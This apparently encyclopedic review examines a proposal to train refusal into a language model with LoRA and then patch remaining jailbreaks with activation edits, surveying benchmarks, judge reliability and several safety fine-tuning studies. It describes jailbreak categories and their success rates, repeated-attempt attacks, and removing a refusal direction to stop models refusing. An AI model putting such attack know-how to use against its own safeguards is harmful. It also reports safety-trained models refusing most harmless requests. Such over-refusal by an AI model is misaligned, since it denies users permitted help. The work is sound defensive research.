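# Safety fine-tuning with LoRA followed by activation patches for jailbreaks

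## The two-stage proposal and its background

Safety fine-tuning with LoRA followed by activation patches is a proposed way of making a language model refuse harmful requests. In the first stage, a developer uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to train a small addition to the model's weights so that it refuses harmful requests in general. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around this training, will still work. In the second stage, the developer fixes those failures with activation patches, which are small edits to the numbers the model computes while it runs. Brennen Hill proposed this in one sentence near the end of *HEFT* (2025), a paper about an efficient way to train a model to answer yes/no questions. Hill did not test the idea on any safety problem.

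### Weights and activations

A language model converts text into numbers and uses them to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training sets the model's weights, which then stay the same for every prompt. The activations are intermediate results that the model computes afresh for each prompt. Hill used Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta with about 7 billion weights and 32 layers. For each token, each layer outputs a vector of 4,096 numbers, called the token's activation or hidden state at that layer, which becomes the input to the next layer.

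A developer can change a model's behavior by intervening on its weights or its activations. LoRA works on the weights. It freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to them. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) reports roughly 6 million trainable numbers in a LoRA for Llama-2-7B, less than a thousandth of the model. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) works on the activations. It freezes every weight and trains a small function that alters the activation at a chosen layer and token. Its low-rank form, LoReFT, alters the activation only along a few directions, but even this can have a strong effect. *What is representation finetuning?*, an explainer by the method's developers, describes a demonstration in which an edit along a single direction made a 7-billion-weight model recite up to 2,048 tokens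 of *Alice in Wonderland*.

An activation edit that runs on every prompt affects all of them, just as a weight change does. The edit is local only if it does little on most inputs, or if the developer adds a gate, a component that turns the edit on or off based on the prompt or the activations.

### Jailbreaks and the attack success rate

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with things like violent crime or weapons. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, define a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to bypass those safeguards and get an answer the system would normally refuse to give. They distinguish the hazard (the harm at issue) from the attack (the technique that gets the request through), since one technique can serve many harms. A patch for a jailbreak therefore has to handle a technique that may be used with almost any topic. In the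 benchmark's tests of eight openly downloadable models, role-play and template attacks drew harmful answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encodings, direct override instructions and small changes to the wording succeeded 12.0% to 14.9% of the time.

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts that get a harmful answer. Because models sometimes answer harmful requests without any attack, the ASR needs to be compared with the rate of harmful answers to plain requests. When Maple and colleagues sent 264 requests plainly and then in attacked form, the overall share of harmful answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The rise was larger for violent crime, from 1.56% to 16.67%. Three models gave fewer harmful answers under attack than without it. They may have recognised the attack or failed to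 understand the disguised request, or the scoring may have been wrong; the results do not show which.

Another language model usually judges which answers are harmful, and its errors make the measure less reliable. When Maple and colleagues checked their judge against human labels, it passed 16.4% of harmful answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as harmful. A judge that flagged 37.9% of safe answers on the benchmark could not have produced an overall rate as low as 18.65%, so it must have flagged a smaller share of safe answers there than in the human-labelled sample. How much smaller is unknown, so the absolute rates are rough.

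Cruder judges, such as keyword matching, do much worse. Keyword matching counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success for the attacker. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) applied it to attacks that translate the request into less common languages, and got an average ASR of 96.0% over three models. A language-model judge with a written rubric gave the same attacks an ASR of 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six better judges with human labels. The best one, which splits a harmful request into sub-questions and scores each, agreed with people on 92.3% of one set of answers. Judges that gave a single overall verdict agreed less often.

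Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a harmful request succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% after 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, the version of the model that Hill trained, 100 times each without any attack. Under the rubric judge, half of the requests succeeded at least once. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe or that a patch worked.

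*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two attack success rates (ASRs) can be compared only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each measures its quantity validly. Anyone who wants to credit a patch with lowering the ASR should at least use the same requests, number of tries and judge with and without the patch, and check that the judge scores answers from the patched model as accurately as those from the unpatched one.

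### Over-refusal

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Maple and colleagues call a system that does nothing "vacuously safe". Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and it often happens because the requests resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. A cautious model may refuse because of the wording. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) attribute over-refusal to refusal training itself. The harmful requests in the training data contain harmless phrases as well as harmful content, and the model learns to refuse in response to both. A safety LoRA, which teaches refusal, risks causing over-refusal, as does any patch trained on a narrow set of attacks.

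The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses. Two common test sets are XSTest, which pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure, and OR-Bench, which collects harmless prompts that look risky. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 open models refused harmless prompts and how often they gave unsafe answers to toxic ones, and found almost no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.032). On OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of toxic ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% and gave unsafe answers to 29.71%. Both rates were high for Airavata-7B (40.70% and 11.70%) and low for Qwen-2.5-7B (0.80% and 0.16%).

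A model can evidently refuse most harmful requests and still answer most harmless ones. But this evidence comes from comparing finished models, so it doesn't show whether a developer can make one model refuse more harmful requests without also making it refuse more harmless ones. A report of a lower attack success rate (ASR) needs to include the over-refusal rate, so that readers can tell whether the vulnerability was fixed or the model just refuses more requests overall.

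### Hill's suggestion

Current models still have many jailbreak failures to repair. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes progress in making models robust and layering safeguards, but adds that attackers still succeed at a high rate. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, set a minimal standard for resisting readily accessible jailbreaks in two areas, weapons of mass harm and offensive hacking. Multiple frontier models failed to meet it, even though developers have put the most effort into these areas.

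Hill proposes the two-stage approach in one sentence, as the last of three directions for future work. LoRA would first instil "broad safety principles", and ReFT would then "surgically patch specific, nuanced vulnerabilities or jailbreaks". Hill says this would offer "a more modular and interpretable approach to alignment", but defines neither adjective. "Modular" might refer to an earlier passage in the paper, in which the LoRA-trained model becomes a new base and developers layer several very light ReFT edits on top of it, each for its own sub-skill. The developers of ReFT also describe LoReFT edits as composable. On a natural reading, "modular" would mean that a developer could add or withdraw one repair without changing the rest, and "interpretable" would mean that people can find out what each part does. The hope for interpretability rests on ReFT's origin in research into what activations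 represent.

Hill argues that training should go from coarse to fine, so LoRA first shifts the whole model towards the task, and ReFT then corrects what LoRA left imprecise. Hill conjectures that LoRA moves the relevant directions in activation space to a place where ReFT can work on them more easily, but reports no activation measurements to support this. Hill also lists as future work a gate, a small routing network that would decide from the prompt or the model's internal state whether to apply a ReFT edit at all. Hill does not connect the gate with the jailbreak idea, although a repair for one kind of prompt would seem to need one.

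### What HEFT tested

HEFT stands for Hierarchical Efficient Fine-Tuning. Hill trained Llama-2-7B-chat on BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions from real web searches, each paired with a relevant Wikipedia passage. The model received the passage and the question and had to reply with one word. The training set had 9,427 questions and the test set had 3,270.

In the first stage, Hill trained a rank-8 LoRA and then merged it into the model's weights. In the second, Hill froze the merged model and trained a 4-dimensional LoReFT edit on the output of layer 15. The code applies the edit only at the last token of the prompt. By the LoReFT formula, the edit has about 33,000 trainable parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in the LoRA. Hill ran four versions. An epoch is one pass through the training questions, and the counts of correct answers below are calculated from the percentages.

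| Training | LoRA epochs | ReFT epochs | Accuracy | Correct answers (of 3,270) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT alone | 0 | 20 | 83.36% | 2,726 | 2 h 19 min |
| LoRA alone | 20 | 0 | 85.05% | 2,781 | 6 h 52 min |
| LoRA, then ReFT | 3 | 3 | 85.17% | 2,785 | 1 h 23 min |
| LoRA, then ReFT | 20 | 20 | 85.47% | 2,795 | 9 h 11 min |

Hill sees a "profound synergistic effect" in these figures, mainly because the short two-stage run beat 20 epochs of LoRA by 0.12 percentage points, or four questions, in about a fifth of the time.

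*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a score on questions marked right or wrong as the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the score and n is the number of questions. For a score of 85.17% on 3,270 questions, the standard error is 0.62 points. For the difference between two such scores, treated as independent, it is about 0.88 points. The lead is a small fraction of either standard error.

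Miller recommends comparing models question by question, which usually reduces the uncertainty. Hill publishes only totals, but a four-question lead would be most convincing if the models differed on only four questions and the two-stage model got all four right. Even then, if the models were equally good, one of them would get all four right one time in eight, and researchers normally require a probability of one in twenty or less. The lead is therefore unconvincing however the answers were distributed. Training results also vary from run to run, and Hill reports only one run of each version.

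The lead over ReFT alone is clearer, at 59 questions, or about two standard errors. This is unsurprising, since ReFT alone made only one edit, at one layer.

Even if the short run really did match the long one, Hill did not test how LoRA alone would have done after three epochs. It may already reach 85% by then, with the other 17 epochs adding nothing or doing harm. Yang and colleagues, who trained LoRAs on BoolQ and five other tasks, tested theirs every 1,000 steps and marked the best point, with early stopping in mind. Their full run covered BoolQ about four times. A similar curve for Hill's LoRA would show whether three epochs are enough, and at the pace of the 20-epoch run, they would take about an hour. The time saved in Hill's table comes from running fewer epochs, and a short LoRA-only run would have saved more.

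Other results suggest that LoRA can reach this level on its own. *Full Parameter Fine-tuning for Large Language Models with Limited Resources* (2023) reports 85.2% on BoolQ for LoRA alone, on the older LLaMA-7B and with only 1,000 training examples. *BLoB* (2024) reports 88.09% ± 0.21 for plain LoRA on Llama-2-7B. Prompts and settings differ between these papers, so the figures cannot replace the missing run, but they suggest that better tuning could improve Hill's LoRA baseline. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), a re-test of ten LoRA methods, found that badly chosen learning rates (the size of each training step) had created a false impression of progress over plain LoRA. Hill took common settings from the literature without searching exhaustively for better ones, so any advantage of the two-stage method over LoRA could also be due to a poorly tuned baseline.

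The fairest comparison in the table is between 20 epochs of LoRA and the same 20 epochs followed by 20 of ReFT. Adding ReFT gains 14 questions, or 0.42 points, about half the standard error of the difference. Even if that gain is real, it may come from a difference in training targets in Hill's code. The LoRA stage trains the model to predict the whole text, including the passage and question, while the ReFT stage trains it only on the one-word answer. Extra LoRA training on the answers alone might have done as well, in which case none of the gain would be due to the move from weights to activations.

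The experiment is further still from the use that Hill suggests for safety. Hill trained both stages on the same questions, rather than training the second on those that the LoRA model got wrong. Hill also did not try ReFT before LoRA, so the coarse-to-fine order is untested. BoolQ accuracy does not measure how an edit affects the rest of the model's behaviour, including whether it causes over-refusal. Someone who knows that a model has been patched can also look for a prompt that gets past the patch, which a fixed set of BoolQ questions does not test.

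As a plan for safety, the proposal comes down to three claims, of which HEFT bears only on the first, and weakly.

- The two stages together beat either one alone. For jailbreaks that means a lower ASR at the same rate of over-refusal, after comparable training.
- Developers can change the parts separately, so that adding or removing one patch does not undo the LoRA or the other patches.
- People can see what each part does, well enough to predict which prompts it will affect.

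## Training broad refusal into the weights with LoRA

The first stage of Hill's proposal needs a safety LoRA. Several groups have trained such adapters, as LoRA updates are also called, and the adapters nearly always make a model refuse more harmful requests. The side effects vary, because in some experiments the model keeps almost all its other abilities, while in others it refuses nearly everything.

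### The low-rank update

Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by several weight matrices. LoRA freezes a matrix W and adds a trainable term:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The product BA has the same shape as W, but its rank is at most r, so it can change the output along at most r directions. The number α is a fixed scaling factor. Developers usually start B at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before B and A were added.

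A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, A and B have 32,768 numbers each, so LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the matrix. At rank 1 it trains 8,192.

After training, the developer can compute W′ once and store it in place of W, so the model runs as fast as it did before. Keeping BA separate takes some extra computation, but the developer can remove it later or put it behind a gate, as the method CLEAR does.

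### Refusal training step by step

1. The developer collects harmful prompts, which may be plain requests or requests already wrapped in a jailbreak.
2. The developer pairs each prompt with a safe answer, either a stock refusal or a longer reply written for that prompt.
3. The model reads the prompt and assigns a probability to each token of the safe answer. The lower those probabilities, the higher the loss.
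4. An optimiser adjusts A and B to reduce the loss, while W stays fixed. This usually takes several passes through the data.
5. The developer merges the finished adapter into the weights or stores it separately.

These steps don't penalise the model for refusing harmless requests, so many developers add harmless prompts with helpful answers and minimise a weighted sum of the losses on harmful and harmless examples. How well this works depends on which harmless prompts they choose. Xue and colleagues traced over-refusal to harmless phrases in the harmful training data. They rewrote harmful training prompts as harmless ones, keeping as much of the wording as possible. One rewritten prompt asks how to legally get documents from an office filing cabinet. A Llama-3 model with its original refusals removed rejected 3.6% of these prompts before safety training and 100% after training on harmful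 data alone. When harmless examples made up four-fifths of the weight in the loss, it still rejected 71%.

Harmless training examples reduced over-refusal more when they resembled the harmful ones. With about 22,000 general-purpose examples in the mix, the same model refused 99.85% of prompts from a hard part of OR-Bench and 95.75% of grade-school maths problems. With 248 harmless examples made from the harmful training prompts, it refused 59.21% and 0.99%. However, the attack success rate (ASR) on one set of harmful prompts was 7.95% instead of 1.36%. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by keyword, so the rates are rough, but the fall from 95.75% to 0.99% is too large to be explained by detection errors.

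### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provide the most favourable evidence for a safety LoRA. They started with instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which had already been trained to follow users' requests. For safety data, they used about 4,000 examples covering 15 types of attack from SafeEdit, a collection of jailbreak prompts with safe answers. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and people corrected them where a classifier found problems.

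They trained each model in three ways: full fine-tuning (which changes every weight) on the safety data alone, full fine-tuning on the safety data plus 12,000 general examples, and LoRA on the safety data alone. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. WildJailbreak and SALAD-Bench are sets of harmful prompts, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, MATH-500 contains competition math problems, and MT-Bench scores open-ended conversation out of 10.

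| Training | WildJailbreak ASR | SALAD-Bench ASR | MMLU | MATH-500 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.30% | 24.62% | 54.48% | 45.8% | 7.43 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.05% | 0.02% | 9.34% | 32.6% | 6.06 |
| Full, safety and general data | 15.30% | 3.22% | 63.41% | 42.0% | 7.10 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 0.45% | 0.24% | 53.49% | 45.6% | 7.31 |

LoRA gave nearly all the safety of full fine-tuning on the same data and lost about one point on MMLU. The model in the second row probably scored 9.34% because it often didn't pick an answer, not because it forgot its facts. MMLU questions have four options, so picking letters at random would score about 25%. Mou and colleagues read the outputs of such models and found that they frequently refused harmless instructions.

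The other two models improved less in relative terms. On WildJailbreak, LoRA lowered the ASR from 40.05% to 7.80% for Qwen and from 56.70% to 7.15% for Mistral, which also lost 3.5 points on MMLU. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour a safe answer over an unsafe one, was less effective, and with LoRA it lowered Llama's ASR only from 18.30% to 11.15%.

Some of the test attacks that Mou and colleagues describe as unseen may use techniques that also appear in the adapter's training data, because SafeEdit's attack prompts come from online sources. More importantly, they ran no dedicated test of over-refusal. The MMLU and MT-Bench scores show that the model doesn't refuse everything, but they give little evidence of how it responds to harmless prompts that look dangerous.

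### Repairing jailbreaks with more LoRA

Mou and colleagues also tried something close to Hill's second stage, but by updating weights. They split the 15 attack types into three groups and trained in three rounds, adding one group each time, as a developer might after each new batch of reported jailbreaks. Llama's ASR on WildJailbreak fell from 18.30% to 10.80%, then 5.75%, then 1.50%. Its MMLU score ended at 53.70%, less than a point below where it started. Qwen's ASR fell from 40.05% to 14.55% over the three rounds.

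Training in rounds did somewhat worse than training on all the attacks at once, which brought the ASR down to 0.45% for Llama and 7.80% for Qwen. Still, the results show that a developer can keep repairing jailbreaks with LoRA while the model loses little general ability. Another round of LoRA is therefore a simple alternative against which to judge an activation patch.

Mou and colleagues call their adapters "plug-and-play", but they only added rounds and did not remove an earlier one to see whether the later ones still worked. They also fixed their attacks in advance, and they list attackers who adapt to the trained model as an open problem.

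### Whether the update stays out of the way

Mou and colleagues explain the small loss of ability geometrically. Singular value decomposition breaks any matrix into pairs of input and output directions, ordered by how much the matrix scales each input direction. If the LoRA update acts only on input directions that the original matrix maps to zero, it adds nothing to the output for inputs along the directions the original matrix uses, so the two do not interfere.

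To test this, they took the eight strongest input directions of each original matrix and of each update and computed the cosine of the angle between every pair. A cosine of 0 means two directions are perpendicular, and 1 means they are the same. The largest cosines were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.016, and the largest of 64 such cosines would be about 0.04, so a low value is roughly what unrelated directions would give. The test also covers only eight of the thousands of directions to which the original matrix responds. If that matrix has full rank, it responds to every direction to some degree, and no update can be perpendicular to all of them. The result still shows that LoRA avoids the strongest directions and full fine-tuning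 does not.

Activation measurements give more direct evidence about interference. Mou and colleagues ran 400 harmless and jailbreak prompts through the models and measured how far training had moved the activation at the last token. LoRA moved it less than full fine-tuning did on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks, even though LoRA had changed the weights more in most layers. A safety adapter should have this effect, regardless of the angles between the weight directions.

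LoRAs trained on finance or code reduced general ability more than LoRAs trained on safety did, and their updates overlapped more with the original weights.

### Reasoning models and the safety tax

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Safety training often makes them worse at maths, science and code, a loss known as the safety tax. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) suspected that full fine-tuning changes far more than refusal requires. They found that full fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter model altered most weight matrices along an effective 40 to 100 directions, whereas earlier research had suggested that one or a few directions can control refusal.

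One study trained three reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, on plain harmful requests. Each training response was one sentence of reasoning, saying that the model should not answer, followed by a refusal. LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did on StrongREJECT, a set of 310 harmful requests. Their reasoning scores stayed close to those of the original models, with slight losses in a few cases, such as the 14B model on code.

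Xue and Mirzasoleiman then looked for the smallest effective update in the 14B model. Rank 1 gave the best trade-off between safety and reasoning on competition maths, and close to the best on graduate-level science. Applying LoRA only to the up-projection matrix in each layer's feed-forward block worked at least as well as applying it to the whole block. Training only the middle 16 of the 48 layers (layers 17 to 32) was often enough, while training only early or late layers gave noticeably worse results. A rank-1 update to those 16 middle up-projections has about 300,000 trainable parameters, calculated from the model's dimensions.

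The theoretical support for the method is a proof about a much simpler system, a linear model that has learned one task and then trains on another. In this model, full fine-tuning learns the new task and forgets the old one. LoRA can learn the new task and retain the old one under two conditions, which depend on each task's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions that carry most of the task. C denotes the error of a model that always outputs zero.

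- The rank must be large enough for the new task. At rank r, the error on the new task is at least C(1 − r/D_new), where D_new is that task's intrinsic dimension.
- Spare rank must do little harm. If r exceeds what the new task needs by Δ, the error on the old task is at most about CΔ/D_old, where D_old is the intrinsic dimension of the old task.

Spare rank does harm because training uses it to erase the strongest parts of the old solution, though these parts add only small errors on the new data. If the old ability is spread over many directions, losing a few does little damage. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that reasoning is spread out this way and that refusal needs few directions. But their proof assumes that the two tasks use perpendicular input directions, so it cannot explain why safety and reasoning would be separate in a real model. When they measured how much the updates overlapped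 with the original weights, LoRA's overlap was often only slightly smaller than full fine-tuning's. Forcing the overlap lower brought modest and inconsistent gains.

#### Conflicting results on instruction-tuned models

The theory predicts that LoRA will do worse when the ability it must preserve is low-dimensional. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model without long reasoning, and LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and usefulness. They suggest that following instructions is a simpler, lower-dimensional ability than reasoning.

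This is hard to reconcile with the results of Mou and colleagues, whose models were all instruction-tuned. Their Llama model kept nearly all of its MT-Bench score, and MT-Bench largely tests instruction following. Their MMLU and MATH-500 results conflict less clearly, because those benchmarks measure knowledge and maths, which may be high-dimensional even in instruction-tuned models. The proof's bound on spare rank also doesn't explain the failed run if that run used the experiments' default of rank 1, except perhaps through layers that needed no change. At rank 1, a matrix that needs any safety change has no spare rank.

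Other differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. The model that failed had 1.5 billion weights, while Mou and colleagues used models with 7 to 14 billion. Its default learning rate was five times higher, and it was trained on formulaic refusals instead of replies written for each prompt. Its usefulness was tested on three short reading and commonsense tasks. Neither group varied these factors one at a time.

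Small models can learn refusal through a rank-1 LoRA. In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one as a baseline on each of ten instruction-tuned models, using plain harmful requests and an equal number of harmless ones. The average ASR on WildJailbreak's attacks fell from 44.5% to 7.6%, and the ASR for Llama-3.2-1B fell from 40.5% to 1.4%. The paper does not report how this affected the models' other abilities, so the trade-off that Xue and Mirzasoleiman found remains possible.

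The same baseline stopped most of the jailbreaks it was tested on, although its training data contained none. A first stage of plain refusal training can therefore leave much less for a second stage to fix. Xue and Mirzasoleiman, however, left jailbreaks out of their tests because they thought jailbreaks usually call for other defences, such as classifiers or interventions while the model runs. This is close to Hill's division of labour.

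### When a safety LoRA refuses almost everything

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) got a far worse result from LoRA, which they used as a baseline for their own method in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*. They trained six instruction-tuned models on five categories of harmful request (crime, hate, health, legal and sexual), one category at a time, with about 700 prompts each. Every training prompt was harmful and was paired with a stock refusal. The 30 resulting models refused 93% to 100% of harmful prompts, but they also refused 18.6% to 99.2% of ordinary harmless ones, up from about 1% before training.

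Llama-3.1-8B refused at least 92% of harmless prompts in all five cases. The same model lost about one point of MMLU when Mou and colleagues trained it, also without harmless data.

| | Mou and colleagues | Xue and Mirzasoleiman | Kasliwal and colleagues (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Instruction-tuned, 7–14B | Reasoning, 7–14B | Instruction-tuned, 1–12B |
| Harmful prompts | 4,000 jailbreaks | Plain requests | About 700 plain requests per category |
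| Safe answers | Written for each prompt | One-sentence thought, then refusal | Stock refusals |
| Harmless examples | None | None | None |
| Rank | 8 (16 for the 14B model) | 1 | 32 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |

Different benchmarks cannot explain the gap. Only Kasliwal and colleagues counted refusals directly, but Mou and colleagues' model scored 7.31 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which it could not have done if it refused nine in ten ordinary requests.

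The amount of training data can't explain the difference either. Kasliwal and colleagues made four passes through about 700 examples, or about 2,800 in all. Mou and colleagues had 4,000 examples, so even a single pass would have used more.

The content of the training data may matter. A model can learn to produce stock refusals without paying attention to the prompt, which is harder when each answer is written to fit its prompt. Jailbreak prompts also look unlike everyday questions, so an adapter trained on them might learn to refuse prompts in that style without refusing ordinary questions. It could still refuse harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, but Mou and colleagues did not report on this. Good data was not enough by itself, because full fine-tuning on the same SafeEdit examples produced the Llama model that scored 9.34% on MMLU.

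The strength of the update is the most likely cause. Kasliwal and colleagues used a higher rank than Mou and colleagues, and a learning rate ten times higher. Strength also had a large effect in another of their experiments, where they trained one LoRA copy of Gemma-3-4B to refuse and another to comply, then added the same difference between the two to the original model at increasing strengths. In the health category, the model refused 47.2% of harmful prompts and 4.2% of harmless ones at strength 1.0. It refused 89.0% and 40.2% at 1.5, and 99.0% and 89.2% at 2.0.

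This evidence is indirect, since subtracting the copy that complies may cancel changes that ordinary refusal training would keep. Training on the data from Kasliwal and colleagues at the lower learning rate, and on SafeEdit at the higher one, would settle the question. The higher rate is common in research on over-refusal. Both *Discern Truth from Falsehood* and *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026) train their safety LoRAs at that rate, with rank 8 and three or four passes over the data. Some of the over-refusal in that research may come from training too hard.

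A developer who trains the first stage should test harmless prompts at several points during training and stop before the model starts refusing them. Kasliwal and colleagues could not do this with their LoRA baseline because they used a finished adapter as it was.

### Narrow edits to the weights

C-Δθ, the method that Kasliwal and colleagues propose, also changes weights, but only a chosen few. It has two steps.

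First, the researchers look for the part of the model that matters most for refusal. For each harmful prompt, they run the model once with the opening of a refusal attached and once with the opening of a helpful answer. They estimate how much each output channel of the feed-forward blocks contributes to the difference in next-token probabilities between the two runs. They then select the top 15% or 20% of channels, which hold less than 5% of the model's weights.

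Second, they train one copy of the model to refuse and another to comply, and allow only the selected weights to change. They then add a multiple of the difference to the original model:

θ′ = θ + s(θ_refuse − θ_comply)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and s is a strength the researchers tune. The result is an ordinary model that runs without any extra components.

On crime prompts, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 42.2% to 83.6% for harmful prompts, and only from 1.2% to 2.6% for harmless ones. With the same kind of edit but no selection, the rates were 86.0% for harmful prompts and 15.4% for harmless ones. The edit worked less well on health and legal questions. In the worst case, Gemma-3-12B refused only 14.2% of harmful health prompts after the edit.

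Choosing the highest-ranked channels helps, but Gemma-3-4B refused most harmful crime prompts even without it. The model refused 90.8% of them when Kasliwal and colleagues edited the highest-ranked channels and 79.8% when they edited the lowest-ranked. It refused 2.8% of harmless prompts in both cases. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

The location of the selected channels also conflicts with the results on reasoning models. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the channels are in layers 1 to 6 and the last layer, with few in the middle, whereas Xue and Mirzasoleiman got their best trade-off from the middle layers. They also found the down-projection, the matrix that C-Δθ edits, to be a poor place for LoRA. Both findings may be right, since the models and methods differ, but a developer cannot yet identify one place in a model where refusal is located.

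NeST, from Behrouzi and colleagues, makes an even smaller edit. It trains a simple classifier on each layer's activations to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and selects the neurons that most strongly signal harm. It then groups neurons that respond to similar prompts and trains one shared weight change for each group. With 0.4 million trainable parameters on average, it lowered the average ASR on the ten models from 44.5% to 1.1%, compared with 7.6% for the rank-1 LoRA.

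NeST's lead depends on which model judges the answers. When Behrouzi and colleagues scored them with a different safety model, the averages were 3.9% for NeST and 4.4% for LoRA, and the order reversed on Qwen2.5-7B, with 8.1% for NeST and 1.9% for LoRA. NeST refused only 0.9% of harmless prompts, but these came from the same collection of reasoning questions as its harmless training examples and did not resemble harmful requests. The results therefore show that a very small edit can teach refusal, but not that it handles borderline prompts better than LoRA.

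### What "broad" means

In Hill's first stage, the model learns to refuse many kinds of harmful request. "Broad" can describe only this behavior, because the change to the weights can be tiny, as the rank-1 adapters and NeST show.

A small edit trained on one category of harm can also increase refusals in others. After Kasliwal and colleagues edited Llama-3.1-8B for crime alone, its refusal rate on a separate test set rose from 76.2% to 95.0% for hate, from 65.0% to 100% for legal topics and from 67.5% to 97.5% for sexual content. The channels they selected for different categories overlapped heavily. On average, 57% of the channels selected for either of two categories were selected for both, compared with about 11% expected by chance.

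A repair that changes only a few weights can therefore still affect many prompts, and the same could be true of an edit along a few directions in activation space. In either case, a developer who wants a narrow repair has to measure which prompts it affects.

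## Building an activation patch for a jailbreak

The simplest activation patch adds the same vector for every prompt, while more selective patches compute an edit that depends on the prompt. Patches also differ in which examples a developer has to collect and in whether they fix one jailbreak or make the model refuse more prompts of all kinds.

### Steering vectors

To build a steering vector for refusal, a developer runs the model on some requests it refuses and some it answers, and records the activations at one layer. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

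r = (average activation on refused requests) − (average activation on answered requests)

When the model is in use, the patch replaces each activation h at the chosen layer with h + kr. The developer picks the strength k, and a larger k pushes the model harder towards refusal.

Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of 4,096. Two refused requests have the activations (4, 5) and (6, 3), which average (5, 4). Two answered requests have (1, 0) and (3, 0), which average (2, 0). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the steering vector r = (3, 4), which has length 5.

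Dividing r by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), so an activation (x, y) has a component of 0.6x + 0.8y along r, which we call its refusal score. The refused requests score 6.4 and 6.0, and the harmless ones score 0.6 and 1.8. If the model refuses at a score of 4 or more, it answers a jailbreak with the activation (2, 1), which scores 2.0. With k = 0.4, the patch moves the jailbreak to (3.2, 2.6), which scores 4.0, so the model refuses it. The patch also raises the harmless requests' scores to 2.6 and 3.8, but the model still answers them.

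A harmless request that resembles a harmful one, such as the question about killing a Python process, might have the activation (4, 0). It would then score 2.4, which is higher than the jailbreak. The patch raises every prompt's score along r by the same amount, which preserves their order, so any k that blocks the jailbreak also blocks this request. Real models don't follow this arithmetic exactly, because later layers process the shifted activations nonlinearly, but they show the same problem.

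The idea that one direction controls refusal comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model, the researchers averaged activations separately over 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, at every layer and at each of the template tokens that follow the request. They subtracted the harmless averages from the harmful ones and used a small validation set to pick the most effective of these difference vectors. Removing its direction from the activations at all layers made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, while adding the vector at one layer made them refuse harmless ones, including a request to list the health benefits of yoga.

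Arditi and colleagues sorted requests by whether the requests were harmful. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) sorts them by whether the model refused, as in the recipe above. The two methods give similar groups for plain requests to a well-trained model, but different groups for jailbreaks, because jailbreaks are harmful requests that the model answers.

This kind of patch needs only a few hundred ordinary requests and no jailbreaks, and it makes the model refuse more in general. *Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) used it as a baseline on Qwen3.5-4B. At the strength that worked best, k = 0.3, it helped against single-prompt jailbreaks but much less against attacks spread over several turns. It also raised over-refusal by 10 to 18 percentage points.

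Choosing a more specific refusal direction may not help. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model can't do the task. The directions differed, but steering along any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

### Vectors made from jailbreaks

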